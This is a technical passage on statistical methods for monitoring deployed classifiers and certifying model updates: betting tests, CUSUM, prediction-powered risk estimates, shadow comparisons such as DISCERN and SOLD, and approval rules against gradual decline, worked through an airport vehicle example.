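An input monitor might well have reacted to all of these changes, since each one is plainly visible. Using true labels does not by itself avoid this problem. The paper also ran a test that looks for any departure from a constant data distribution, and gave it information about the model's errors. The test behaved much the same under slow harmless drift as under slow harmful drift, because it had no tolerance to compare the change against.

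In these experiments, the damaged images arrived from the start of each run, so the record contained no earlier period of good performance. That omission matters for a retrained classifier.

### Restarting the record at an update

A running average remembers the old model. Suppose the incumbent has processed 100 labelled batches at an error rate of 2.5%, the alarm threshold is 7.5%, and an update raises the error rate to 10%. After $m$ further batches, the running risk is

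$$\frac{100 \times 0.025 + m \times 0.10}{100 + m}$$

This exceeds 0.075 only when $m$ is greater than 200. Even an operator who knew every error rate exactly would have to wait for more than 200 bad batches, because $H_0$ is true until then. Tighter bounds won't fix this, because the problem is the hypothesis being tested.

When the record is long, the running average can also be slow to reflect a good update. If the error rate is 10% for 100 batches and an update then lowers it to 2.5%, the average stays above the threshold for another 50 batches.

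The operator should therefore start a new record when the new model takes over. The running risk is then 10% from the first batch, and the delay depends only on how quickly the evidence accumulates. The restarted test needs a new reference risk, since the old one describes a different classifier. Each restart also adds to the chance of a false alarm, so a system that will be updated many times needs a limit on the total chance across all restarts.

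### Betting against the model

An operator can test the risk at each step instead of the running average. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the expected loss, given everything observed so far, stays at or below a fixed limit $\tau$ at every step. A short spell of high risk then counts as a violation even if the long-run average stays low.

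Their test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is worse than the limit. If $z_i$ is the $i$-th loss, the wealth after $t$ labels is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \tau)\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and $1/\tau$ and may depend only on earlier losses. As long as the expected loss stays within the limit, each factor is at most 1 on average, so no betting strategy has an expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20.

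With a limit of 7.5% and a fixed stake of 0.36, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.33 and each correct answer by 0.973. If the true error rate is 10%, the wealth grows by about 0.4% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 730 labels, or 15 batches of 50.

A long period of good performance also delays the betting test's alarm. With the same stake, 100 batches at an error rate of 2.5% would reduce the wealth to about $10^{-42}$, and at a 10% error rate it would take about 475 more batches just to return to 1. The adaptive rule that Timans and colleagues use avoids this drop in wealth by staking nothing while the average loss so far is below the limit. But in this example it wouldn't start to bet until that average passed 7.5%, which would take the same 200 batches as before.

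They therefore compute the tracker from a sliding window of recent losses, which shortens the delay but makes misleading streaks more likely to cause false alarms. In one experiment, a classifier trained on everyday photographs had to recognise pictures of house numbers as outliers while their share of the stream rose in steps. With a window of 50 losses, an uncorrected average often raised the alarm too early. Among the methods that kept false alarms within the guarantee, the betting test followed the true risk most closely. It also had the shortest delays of those methods on satellite images, where the change came from real shifts in land use over several years.

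### Changes at an unknown time

Restarting the record at an update is easy because the operator chooses when the update happens. Change-point detection handles changes that happen at unknown times, such as the first freezing fog or a camera slipping slightly in its mount. In its basic form, it starts a new test with every labelled input and raises an alarm as soon as any of these tests rejects $H_0$. At least one test therefore has a record that begins just after the change.

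A method called CUSUM achieves much the same with a single number. If $G_t = 1 + \lambda_t(z_t - \tau)$ is the betting factor for the latest label, it computes

$$U_t = G_t \cdot \max(1, U_{t-1})$$

starting from $U_0 = 0$ (a different quantity from the reference bound above), and raises the alarm when $U_t$ reaches a level $A$. Whenever the wealth has fallen below 1, the next bet starts from 1 again, so a long good record can't hold it down.

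The price is a weaker promise about false alarms. A detector that keeps starting afresh will eventually raise one. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least $A$ observations, and that the probability of one within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/A$. A higher $A$ means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. If the error rate rises to $r$ and every input gets a label, the delay is roughly

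$$\frac{\ln A}{h(r)}, \qquad h(r) = r \ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}$$

The quantity $h(r)$ measures how much evidence an average label supplies. It is tiny when $r$ is close to the limit:

| Limit | True error rate | Labels needed, $A$ = 1,000 | Labels needed, $A$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 10% | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 3.0% | 4.0% | 4,400 | 8,900 |
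| 3.0% | 3.4% | 26,000 | 52,000 |

At 200 labels a week, $A$ = 1,000 guarantees an average of only five weeks before a false alarm, while $A$ = 1,000,000 guarantees about 96 years and only doubles the delay. The delay therefore depends much more on how small an excess must be detected than on how rare false alarms must be. The last row compares the airport candidate with the fixed requirement of 3.0%, and the operator's few hundred labels are far too few to show that it fails.

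### Adding unlabelled images

The vehicle has far more images than labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds them to supervised risk monitoring by letting a second model supply stand-in labels. At each step there are $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and $N$ images $\tilde x_j$ without. If $\tilde y$ denotes a stand-in label, the estimate of the risk is

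$$\hat R^{\text{PP}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(f(\tilde x_j), \tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), \tilde y_i)$$

The first term is the error rate on the unlabelled images, measured against the second model's stand-in labels. The last term subtracts the error rate measured the same way on the labelled images. These two terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the stand-in labels are.

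Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 5.0% of 10,000 unlabelled images. On 500 labelled images, it disagrees with the second model on 5.4% and with the true labels on 3.4%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is 5.0 + 3.4 − 5.4 = 3.0%. The labelled images were apparently slightly harder than usual, and the large unlabelled sample corrects for that.

The factor $\eta$ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the stand-in labels. The best value is

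$$\eta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u, \tilde u)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde u)}$$

where $u$ is the true loss and $\tilde u$ the loss according to the stand-in label. If the second model's judgement of an answer has no relation to whether the answer is right, the covariance is zero and the method ignores it. The monitor estimates $\eta^*$ from earlier data only, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee.

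In experiments, prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm somewhat sooner than supervised monitoring. One test used photographs with increasing noise, and each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The risk passed the limit at step 600. Supervised monitoring raised the alarm about 200 steps later, and the prediction-powered version about 160 steps later. For a language model answering questions, the delays were about 250 steps with supervised monitoring and 220 with the prediction-powered version. The alarm came earlier when the stand-in labels were better, with the average ranging from step 509 to step 450 across five labelling models. The experiments permitted a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for an alarm that might take a vehicle out of service.

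A poor second model can even slow detection if the method relies on it too heavily. The estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1 + \eta$, and this wider range loosens the bounds, so the stand-in labels have to reduce the variance enough to compensate. That may be difficult for a vehicle whose small classifier learned from a larger model's outputs, as in the cloud-retraining loop of Zhu and colleagues. If the larger model also supplies the stand-in labels, they will tend to contain the same mistakes that the classifier learned from it.

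### Using inputs to decide when to buy labels

Cao instead uses unlabelled inputs to decide when to request labels. The monitor sees every input, but under normal conditions it may label only a share $b$ of them. If it labels every hundredth image, a change that comes just after a labelled one goes unnoticed for at least 99 images. Cao proves that a rule that decides when to label using only earlier labels has a worst-case delay of at least about $\ln A / h(r) + 1/b$ when labels are scarce. A rule that labels everything once the inputs look unusual can avoid the $1/b$ term if the harmful change also alters the inputs. The alarm itself still depends entirely on true labels.

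In simulations, the input-triggered rule took about 1,300 inputs to raise the alarm, however small the budget was. The fastest label-only rule slowed from 4,692 inputs to 20,601 as the budget shrank. On two prediction tasks with American census data, the best label-only rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input-triggered rule.

The triggered rule can miss a rise in errors when the inputs stay the same, and it can spend labels on harmless changes. When Cao raised the error rate without altering the inputs, the rule failed to detect the change within 200,000 inputs in all 500 runs of one setting. A hybrid that also sampled labels on a separate schedule missed it in 49 runs. In another test, a model trained on Californian incomes made fewer errors in Washington, D.C., but the inputs looked different, so the triggered rule requested more than 99% of the labels there. The first snow at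 the airport could use up the review budget in the same way.

A bad update doesn't change the inputs, at least until the vehicle's new behaviour alters what it encounters, so a trigger based on the inputs is the wrong tool for catching it. But the operator knows when the update happens, so it can schedule many labels for the new model's first days and return to sparse sampling afterwards.

### Consecutive video frames

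Supervised and prediction-powered monitoring both assume that the labelled inputs are independent, but consecutive video frames are strongly dependent. If a camera takes ten images a second and a mechanic kneels in view for three seconds, a classifier that gets the first image wrong will probably get most of the other 29 wrong too.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. For $n$ images in groups of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between the errors within a group, it is

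$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 encounters of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.9 between frames in the same encounter, the 3,000 labelled frames contain about as much information as 111 independent ones. A monitor that treats all 3,000 as independent will greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

In the betting example above, eleven errors in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 23.6, past the alarm level of 20. Misclassifying one kneeling mechanic for little more than a second would be enough to trigger the alarm, even if the error rate over the whole month was 2.5%.

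Timans and colleagues don't require independence, but their hypothesis concerns the expected loss given everything observed so far. Once the classifier has misread the mechanic in one frame, the expected loss on the next frame may be 0.9, far above any sensible limit. The alarm is then formally correct but of little use to an operator who wants to know whether the update raised the average error rate.

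A better approach is to treat each encounter as one observation. The operator can label one randomly chosen frame from each encounter, or average the losses of its frames into a single number between 0 and 1. The operator must calculate the reference risk the same way, because averaging over encounters gives long and short ones equal weight. Encounters on the same snowy morning will still resemble each other, though much less than frames a tenth of a second apart. The image experiments described above do not test this remedy, because they all use separate still pictures.

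Counting encounters instead of frames leaves fewer labels. If the airport vehicle has 200 encounters a day and the operator labels one frame from each, collecting the 26,000 labels in the table would take more than four months, and the snow would probably be gone by then. With ten vehicles using the same classifier, it would take about two weeks, if the operator can afford to label 2,000 images a day.

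## Comparing the old and the new model on the same inputs

When an alarm compares a model with its own earlier performance, a drop could come from the update or from worse weather. The operator can separate the two by giving the old and new models the same images. In *shadow running*, one model controls the vehicle while another processes the same live inputs, and the system records the second model's answers without acting on them. The new model runs in shadow before the update. The old model can do so afterwards, which lets the operator keep measuring its error rate under current conditions. Both models receive the same images, including any with snow or low sun, so the difference between their error rates on those images is the update effect.

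The shadow model needs computing time, which is scarce on a vehicle. The operator can run it on only every tenth image, or store images and run both models on them overnight. Stored images should go through exactly the version that the vehicle runs, since a change made for efficiency can alter the outputs.

### Why only disagreements matter

When both models give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't change the difference between their error counts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* traces this observation to McNemar (1947), whose test for paired percentages uses only cases where one side is right and the other is wrong.

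In the sample of 10,000 labelled winter images, the incumbent alone was right on 110 and the candidate alone on 170. If the models were equally good, each of these 280 images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

$$\frac{(170 - 110)^2}{170 + 110} \approx 12.9$$

Equally good models would produce a value this large about once in 3,000 samples. If the operator had tested each model on a separate set of 10,000 images and found the same two error rates, equally good models would produce a gap that large about once in 40 samples. Using separate sets gives weaker evidence, even with twice as many images in total, because one model may happen to get the harder ones.

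The paired test also needs far fewer labels, because reviewers only have to label the 300 images out of 10,000 on which the two models disagree. These 300 include the 20 images that the models got wrong in different ways, which nobody can identify before labelling.

The same reasoning limits the harm an update can do before anyone labels anything. Let $D = \ell(g(x), y) - \ell(f(x), y)$ be the difference between the candidate's loss and the incumbent's on one input, and let $A$ be 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree. Equal answers have equal losses, so $D = 0$ whenever $A = 0$. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, and $\rho$ is the disagreement rate, then

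$$|R_t(g) - R_t(f)| = |\mathbb{E}[D A]| \le B\,\mathbb{P}(A = 1) = B\rho$$

With a loss of 1 for each error, the risk difference can't exceed the disagreement rate. At the airport, the update can't have changed the error rate by more than 3.0 percentage points in either direction. This limit is crude, since the true change is −0.6 points, but computing it requires no labels. If errors on crouching people have a weight of 7, the limit becomes seven times as wide.

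The derivation assumes that the model's answer is the only part of its output that affects the loss. Suppose the planner brakes for a "person" only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.8, and the update lowers the confidence from 0.85 to 0.75. The label hasn't changed, but the vehicle no longer brakes. The operator can fix this by treating "person, above 0.8" and "person, below 0.8" as different answers. For losses that vary smoothly with the confidence, *Pay Only for Disagreement* replaces the disagreement rate with the average difference between the two models' scores, multiplied by the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the scores.

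An operator with a fixed number of labels can also choose which inputs to label. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, compare a baseline model with a challenger when old test data are missing or no longer representative. They draw new inputs for labelling with unequal probabilities, chosen to maximise the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference). Their method, like McNemar's, assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who repeats either test every week will get the false alarms that confidence sequences prevent.

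### The DISCERN protocol

*Pay Only for Disagreement* combines the disagreement bound with confidence sequences in a protocol called DISCERN. The operator sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted error probability $\delta$. DISCERN can then reach two verdicts. "Safe" asserts that the candidate's risk exceeds the incumbent's by less than $\varepsilon$. "Regression" asserts that the candidate's risk is higher than the incumbent's. The procedure is as follows:

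1. Run both models on the live inputs and record whether they agree. Compute a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate. As soon as $B$ times its upper limit is below $\varepsilon$, issue the verdict "safe". This step uses no labels.
2. If the disagreement rate is too high for that, request the true label of each disagreement with a probability $\pi$ that never falls below a fixed minimum. For every input, compute $Z = A\,\frac{L}{\pi}\,D$, where $L$ is 1 if a reviewer labels the input and 0 otherwise.
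3. Compute a confidence sequence for the mean of $Z$. Issue "safe" when its upper limit is below $\varepsilon$, and "regression" when its lower limit is above 0.

Dividing by $\pi$ is the same inverse weighting that corrects for biased labels, and it makes the mean of $Z$ equal to the true risk difference. The operator splits $\delta$ between the two confidence sequences, so the probability of ever issuing a false verdict is at most $\delta$, however often anyone checks.

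If the tolerance is 0.5 points and the candidate is worse by 0.3, both verdicts are true, and the comparison returns the one whose limit is crossed first. In the paper's experiments, some routinely refreshed language models that were slightly worse than their predecessors received the verdict "regression". An operator has to decide beforehand whether that verdict always blocks an update or whether the comparison continues until it is clear that the loss exceeds the tolerance.

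The probability $\pi$ may vary from image to image, depending on earlier results, the image itself, or another model's prediction of which disagreements are suspicious. A poor prediction wastes labels but can't invalidate the verdict. However, the choice must not depend on the true label or on anything that happened because one model was wrong.

Suppose reviewers label a random half of the disagreements at the airport. They should find about 55 images that only the incumbent got right and 85 that only the candidate got right. Now suppose incident reports add another 40 images of the first kind, because staff complained about the vehicle. Doubling the counts to estimate the totals then gives 190 against 170, so the error rate appears to rise by 0.2 percentage points instead of falling by 0.6. Engineers should study those 40 images but leave them out of the estimate.

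### What a verdict costs at the airport

With a disagreement rate of 3.0% and a tolerance of 0.5 points, the operator can't get a verdict without labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* derives a minimum for the average number of labels that any valid procedure needs if it is to certify an equally good candidate with probability $1 - \delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum for a procedure that labels only disagreements is

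$$\frac{\rho^2}{4\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} = \frac{0.03^2}{4 \times 0.005^2} \times 2.12 \approx 19$$

For a procedure that labels images without first checking whether the models agree, it is

$$\frac{\rho}{4\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} = \frac{0.03}{4 \times 0.005^2} \times 2.12 \approx 636$$

The ratio between the two is $1/\rho$, or about 33.

Both figures are loose minimums, so 19 labels is too few to plan on. The paper's proofs support figures four times as high, about 76 and 2,544, and even these are low because the proofs round down. In the hardest case the proof considers, one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. An equally good candidate then loses 50% of the disagreements, and one that is worse by exactly 0.5 points loses 58.3%. Telling these two candidates apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes at least 188 labels on average, or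 about 6,300 without pairing.

Running both models on the same images reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of driving. If the models disagree on 3% of images, the vehicle has to process about 6,300 images to find 188 disagreements. At one image per encounter and 200 encounters a day, that takes about a month.

DISCERN needs more than the minimum. In its experiments with a tolerance of 1 point, certifying an update took about 200 labels for each percentage point of disagreement. That suggests roughly 600 labels at a disagreement rate of 3%, from at least 20,000 inputs. The airport candidate is 0.6 points better than the incumbent, so a tolerance of 0.5 points leaves it a margin of 1.1 points, which makes it about as hard to certify as the updates in those experiments. One vehicle would need at least 100 days to supply the inputs, and ten vehicles at least ten days. A candidate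 only as good as the incumbent would take longer. At a tolerance of 0.5 points, most of the experimental comparisons with a moderate disagreement rate had produced no verdict after 60,000 inputs.

Detecting a decline within a single slice takes even longer. Suppose the operator splits the 5% error probability equally among five slices, one of which is crouching people. They appear in two encounters a day, and the models disagree about them in perhaps one encounter in ten, or once every five days. At a 1% error probability, an alarm requires at least seven disagreements in a row in which the candidate is wrong and the old model is right, which takes at least about five weeks.

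### How DISCERN performed on replayed updates

The experiments replayed 785 pairs of old and new models on data with known true labels. In the main series, the confidence sequence excluded the true risk difference at some point in only one of 4,290 runs. When the new model's error rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than the old model's, the protocol raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of 660 runs, after a median of 964 inputs. It never raised an alarm when the new model was no worse than the old one.

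Of 1,672 runs with harmless updates and a tolerance of 1 point, 56% ended in a "safe" verdict without any labels. In the 163 runs where the disagreement rate was above 1%, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, whereas labelling every input needed 2,906. The saving came from labelling only disagreements. In a separate comparison, a method that used the same auxiliary model to choose its labels, but didn't restrict them to disagreements, needed a median of 1,948 labels, whereas DISCERN needed 70.

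The confidence sequence should fail to contain the running average of the risk difference in at most 5% of runs. It failed in 6.4% of runs when the data changed gradually during the run, and in 15.9% when the data changed in sudden bursts. Restarting it every 2,000 inputs reduced the failures to 0.01% and 6.5% of the restarted windows, respectively. At one image per encounter, the airport vehicle takes ten days of driving to collect 2,000 inputs, which are enough to reveal a large regression but not one of half a point.

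The label counts may not apply directly to a vehicle, because the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and none of its tests involved an autonomous system. In 715 of the 785 pairs, the only change was to the classifier head, the last part of a network, which turns its internal features into a category. Retraining a head from a new random starting point produced a median disagreement rate of practically zero. When Yan and colleagues retrained whole image networks in this way, the old and new networks disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Since the minimum number of labels grows with the square of the disagreement rate, such an update would need about twelve times as many labels as one with a rate of 3%. Label-free certificates will probably be common for small technical changes and rare for a fully retrained network.

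### Which disagreements to label

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) later proposed SOLD, a method that reduces the number of labels further. SOLD distinguishes three outcomes that, unlike DISCERN's verdicts, do not overlap: the update improved accuracy by more than the tolerance, worsened it by more than the tolerance, or made a negligible difference. It also makes fuller use of a judge, a second model that estimates how likely each of the two answers is to be correct. In DISCERN, a judge can only help choose which inputs to label, whereas SOLD also includes the judge's predictions in the estimate and uses the true labels to correct them.

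Neyman allocation, which labels mostly the cases where the judge's predictions are uncertain, gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels, but Zhou and colleagues show that it can work badly when labelling stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Suppose a case scores +1 if only the new model is right and −1 if only the old one is. If the judge assigns a 99% probability to only the new model being right, it predicts a score close to +1. If the reviewer then finds that only the old model was right, the score is almost 2 below the prediction. A case that is labelled a tenth as often as average counts ten times, so this one label would move the estimate by about −20.

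SOLD tests by betting, and no bet may be able to make the wealth negative. The possibility of a −20 therefore limits every stake to about one twentieth of the wealth, even if a −20 never occurs, so evidence accumulates slowly. The remedy is to give each case a minimum labelling rate proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction. Cases where the models agree still need no labels.

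In simulations, Neyman allocation needed more labels as the judge got better. In the hardest setting, its average rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, while SOLD needed 518 with the better judge. On average, DISCERN needed 2.88 times as many labels as SOLD in the simulations, and 2.59 and 6.65 times as many on two collections of questions for language models. Part of this gap may arise because Zhou and colleagues had DISCERN label every disagreement it drew. In the original experiments, this version needed about twice as many labels as the version that labelled only some of them. The tests by Zhou and colleagues also checked DISCERN independently, and its rate of wrong decisions stayed below the permitted 5%.

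For a vehicle, the larger model in the cloud could act as the judge. SOLD draws its cases from a fixed pool, so the operator would first have to store a few weeks of images. With 10,000 stored images and 300 disagreements, it might be simpler to label all 300. The operator would then know, without any sampling error, that the candidate's error rate on these images is 0.6 percentage points lower. For the winter as a whole, an ordinary 95% interval for the improvement still runs from 0.3 to 0.9 points. The operator could be confident that the update hasn't increased the error rate, but not that it has reduced it by more than half a point.

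### Ten sound verdicts and a loss of four points

A vehicle that stays in service for years goes through many updates. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false verdict, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one. DISCERN can divide a single error budget among all future updates, giving the $k$-th update a share proportional to $1/k^2$. If the budget is 5%, the first update gets 3.0% and the tenth gets 0.03%. The number of labels depends on the logarithm of the error probability, so it grows slowly as the shares shrink. By the formula for the minimum, the tenth update needs less than three times as many labels as the first.

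This schedule protects against false certificates, but not against losses that are each within the tolerance and add up over many updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* nevertheless presents it as a protection against gradual decline. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, DISCERN can correctly certify ten updates in a row that each raise the error rate by 0.4 points, which together raise it from 4.0% to 8.0%.

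Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. A trial may show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, and over several generations the treatments get worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same mechanism in medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They simulated several rules for approving updates, using sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software recognises as ill) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it recognises as healthy). An update had to be better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

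In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing models that were a little worse on one measure and better by a smaller amount on the other. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% under a rule that compared each proposal with the current model, but stayed at about 78% under a rule that compared each one with the first model.

An obvious remedy is therefore to use a fixed reference model. The airport operator could keep the original classifier, run it in shadow as well, and require that no later model be more than 1 point worse. If each update lost 0.4 points, the third would fail because the total loss would be 1.2 points. This comparison may need more labels, because models tend to differ more after several updates. If disagreement with the original has grown to 10%, the minimum number of labels is about 2.8 times as high as for the comparison with the latest incumbent, even though the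 tolerance is twice as wide.

The first model can also be too weak a reference. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models first got better and then alternated between worse and better. The rule that compared proposals with the first model approved 43 models on average and ended at 75% on both measures, while the rule that compared them with the current model reached 80%. The first model scored only 70%, so a proposal could lose most of the later gains and still pass. The same would happen at the airport if the original classifier performed poorly on images from a new camera, because almost any candidate would compare well with it.

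Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every previously approved model, and counting an approval as bad if the candidate is unacceptable compared with any of them. Their rule limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It worked in both simulations, with final values of 78% and 80%, but it slowed progress. When the manufacturer kept proposing large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period, compared with 77.1% under the rule that used only the current model. An operator with limited labels might compare each candidate with just two models, the current one and the best approved so far.

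None of these rules works well when which model is better changes over time. Feng and colleagues simulated a proposed model that was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The rule that checks all approved models sometimes approved it at those times, and at the end of the simulation both measures averaged 63%, compared with 77% for the first model. The airport candidate is a similar case, because it does better than the incumbent in snow but worse in sunshine. An operator who approves updates in winter should also compare the models on stored summer images, treating the two seasons as separate slices.

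### The model that steers affects the images

A serious objection to shadow running is that the shadow model receives only the images that the other model's driving produces. Suppose the candidate, running in shadow, misclassifies a kneeling mechanic as clear ground at thirty metres, while the incumbent detects him and stops the vehicle. The record contains one or two errors by the candidate, but we can't tell from it how the candidate would have classified the scene at ten metres, because the vehicle never got that close.

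Write $R^f$ for the risk on the images that arise when the incumbent $f$ steers, and $R^g$ for the risk when the candidate $g$ steers. The full effect of the switch then has two parts:

$$R^g(g) - R^f(f) = \underbrace{R^f(g) - R^f(f)}_{\text{shadow comparison}} + \underbrace{R^g(g) - R^f(g)}_{\text{effect of steering}}$$

Running the candidate in shadow before the update measures its errors only on the images that the incumbent's driving produces. Suppose the candidate misclassifies 7% of close-range images and 3% of all others, while the incumbent misclassifies 4% of both. When the incumbent drives, 10% of the images are close-range, so the candidate's error rate in shadow is 3.4%. If the vehicle tends to brake later with the candidate in control, the close-range share might rise to 30%, which would raise the candidate's error rate to 4.2%. The 0.6-point improvement measured in shadow is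 real, but in this case the vehicle's error rate still rises from 4% to 4.2% after the update.

The low disagreement rate is less reassuring over many encounters. If the models disagree in 3% of encounters and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 encounters is 95%. After a disagreement, the vehicle may be somewhere the other model would not have taken it, and the disagreement bound doesn't cover what happens next. Most such differences probably fade quickly, since an apron looks much the same whether the vehicle stopped a second earlier or later, but the dangerous cases are those in which the differences persist.

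The operator can catch the reversal in the example by continuing the comparison after the switch, with the incumbent in shadow. On the images produced by the candidate's driving, the incumbent errs on 4.0% and the candidate on 4.2%, so the incumbent now does better in the paired test. An operator with several vehicles can also assign the two models to vehicles at random each day. Both models then steer in the same weather, and the comparison includes the effect of their steering. However, the models no longer receive the same images, so this method needs far more labels. It also exposes people to an unproven model.

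*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) accounts for this problem in the approval rule. The method allows conditions to change in response to the models in use, as long as no model's risk can change by more than a known amount from one period to the next. It keeps a range of approval strategies, from cautious to eager, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. Because that loss stays the same however the environment changes, Feng can guarantee that the average loss never exceeds it by more than a chosen margin.

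Both conditions are hard to meet on an airport apron. Declining to classify would mean stopping and calling the remote supervisor, which causes little trouble beside a parked aircraft but a lot on a taxiway. If the operator knew that letting the candidate steer could change its error rate by at most 0.3 points, the measured improvement of 0.6 would guarantee a real one of at least 0.3. But the operator can't get that limit from a shadow record, because the candidate hasn't steered yet, and so has to assume it, estimate it in a simulator, or let the candidate steer under close supervision first.

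## Estimating errors when no true labels arrive

For days after an update, an operator may have no true labels, because reviewers are busy or the vehicle can't upload its images. The images and both models' answers are still available. The update can't have changed the error rate by more than the rate at which the two models disagree, but at 3.0% that limit is too wide to show whether the new model is better or worse. To learn more from the same data, the operator has to assume something about how the images relate to the true labels.

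### Two worlds with the same data

Take the 10,000 winter images again. In world A, the true labels are those of the earlier table: only the incumbent is right on 110 images, and only the candidate on 170. In world B, the images and the answers are the same, but on each of these 280 images the true label is the other model's answer. The candidate's error rate is 0.6 percentage points lower than the incumbent's in world A and 0.6 points higher in world B. The argument then runs as follows:

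1. The verdict of a label-free monitor depends only on the inputs, the models' outputs and data stored beforehand.
2. Worlds A and B have all of these in common.
3. Therefore the monitor gives the same verdict in both worlds.
4. The verdict "better" is false in world B, and the verdict "worse" is false in world A.
5. Therefore a monitor that gives either verdict is wrong in one of the two worlds.

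Choosing at random doesn't help. If the monitor returns "better" with probability $p$ and "worse" otherwise, it is wrong with probability $p$ in world B and $1-p$ in world A, and one of these is at least 50%. The monitor can avoid error by returning "inconclusive", but then it must do so in both worlds. The same reasoning applies to a single model after a change in the weather, since the true labels of the new images may or may not match its predictions.

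One objection to premise 2 is that some pictures determine the label. A sharp picture of a kneeling mechanic could not show a traffic cone, so a monitor could in principle identify the correct model. But it would have to recognise the mechanic where one of the models failed, which makes it another classifier, with errors of its own. The objection does not apply to a dark shape under snow, or a cone whose meaning depends on a new airport rule, because either label could be correct.

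The methods below therefore all add an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) write in *Suitability Filter* that it is impossible in practice to reliably estimate a model's accuracy on new data without specific assumptions about how those data differ from the old.

### Detectors of changed inputs

The simplest assumption is that errors rise if and only if the inputs change. A common test for such a change is to train a separate classifier to tell stored images from new ones. If it succeeds more often than chance would explain, the inputs have changed.

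Both parts of the assumption can fail. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of a well-known set of photographs. The two sets differ only subtly, but classifiers trained on the old one do worse on the new one. With samples of 50 images and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, five detectors of changed data raised the alarm in only 4 to 12% of trials, about the rate expected if nothing had changed. On tissue images from different hospitals, where staining and equipment vary, the same five detected the change in 23 to 89% of trials.

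*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, suggests that engineers may be able to check a correctness monitor just by testing whether it flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. Passing that test shows that the monitor detects alterations, but not whether the classifier makes more errors on the altered images, or whether the monitor would detect a harmful change that is hard to see.

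A *conformal test martingale* looks for change one input at a time, so the operator can check it continuously. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, include a version that needs only inputs:

1. Give every stored input a score for strangeness, such as its distance from the most similar other input.
2. Score the new input in the same way and compute its p-value $p$, which is roughly the share of scores larger than its own, with ties broken at random. A strange input has a small $p$.
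3. Start with a wealth of 1, and multiply it at each step by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$. The stake $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1 and may depend only on earlier p-values.
4. Raise the alarm when the wealth reaches a level $c$.

If the inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally probable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $1/c$, as in the betting test on true labels. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable, so the operator should again use only one frame per encounter.

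Even with exchangeable data, the test reacts to any change in the inputs, harmful or not. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the predictions remain reliable because the training data contain many young adults and their risk varies less. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the mix of ages can stay the same while the predictions fail. In experiments on a survey of medical spending, the input-only martingale rose after a shift that did not make the predictions less reliable, and stayed low when the relation between inputs and answers changed.

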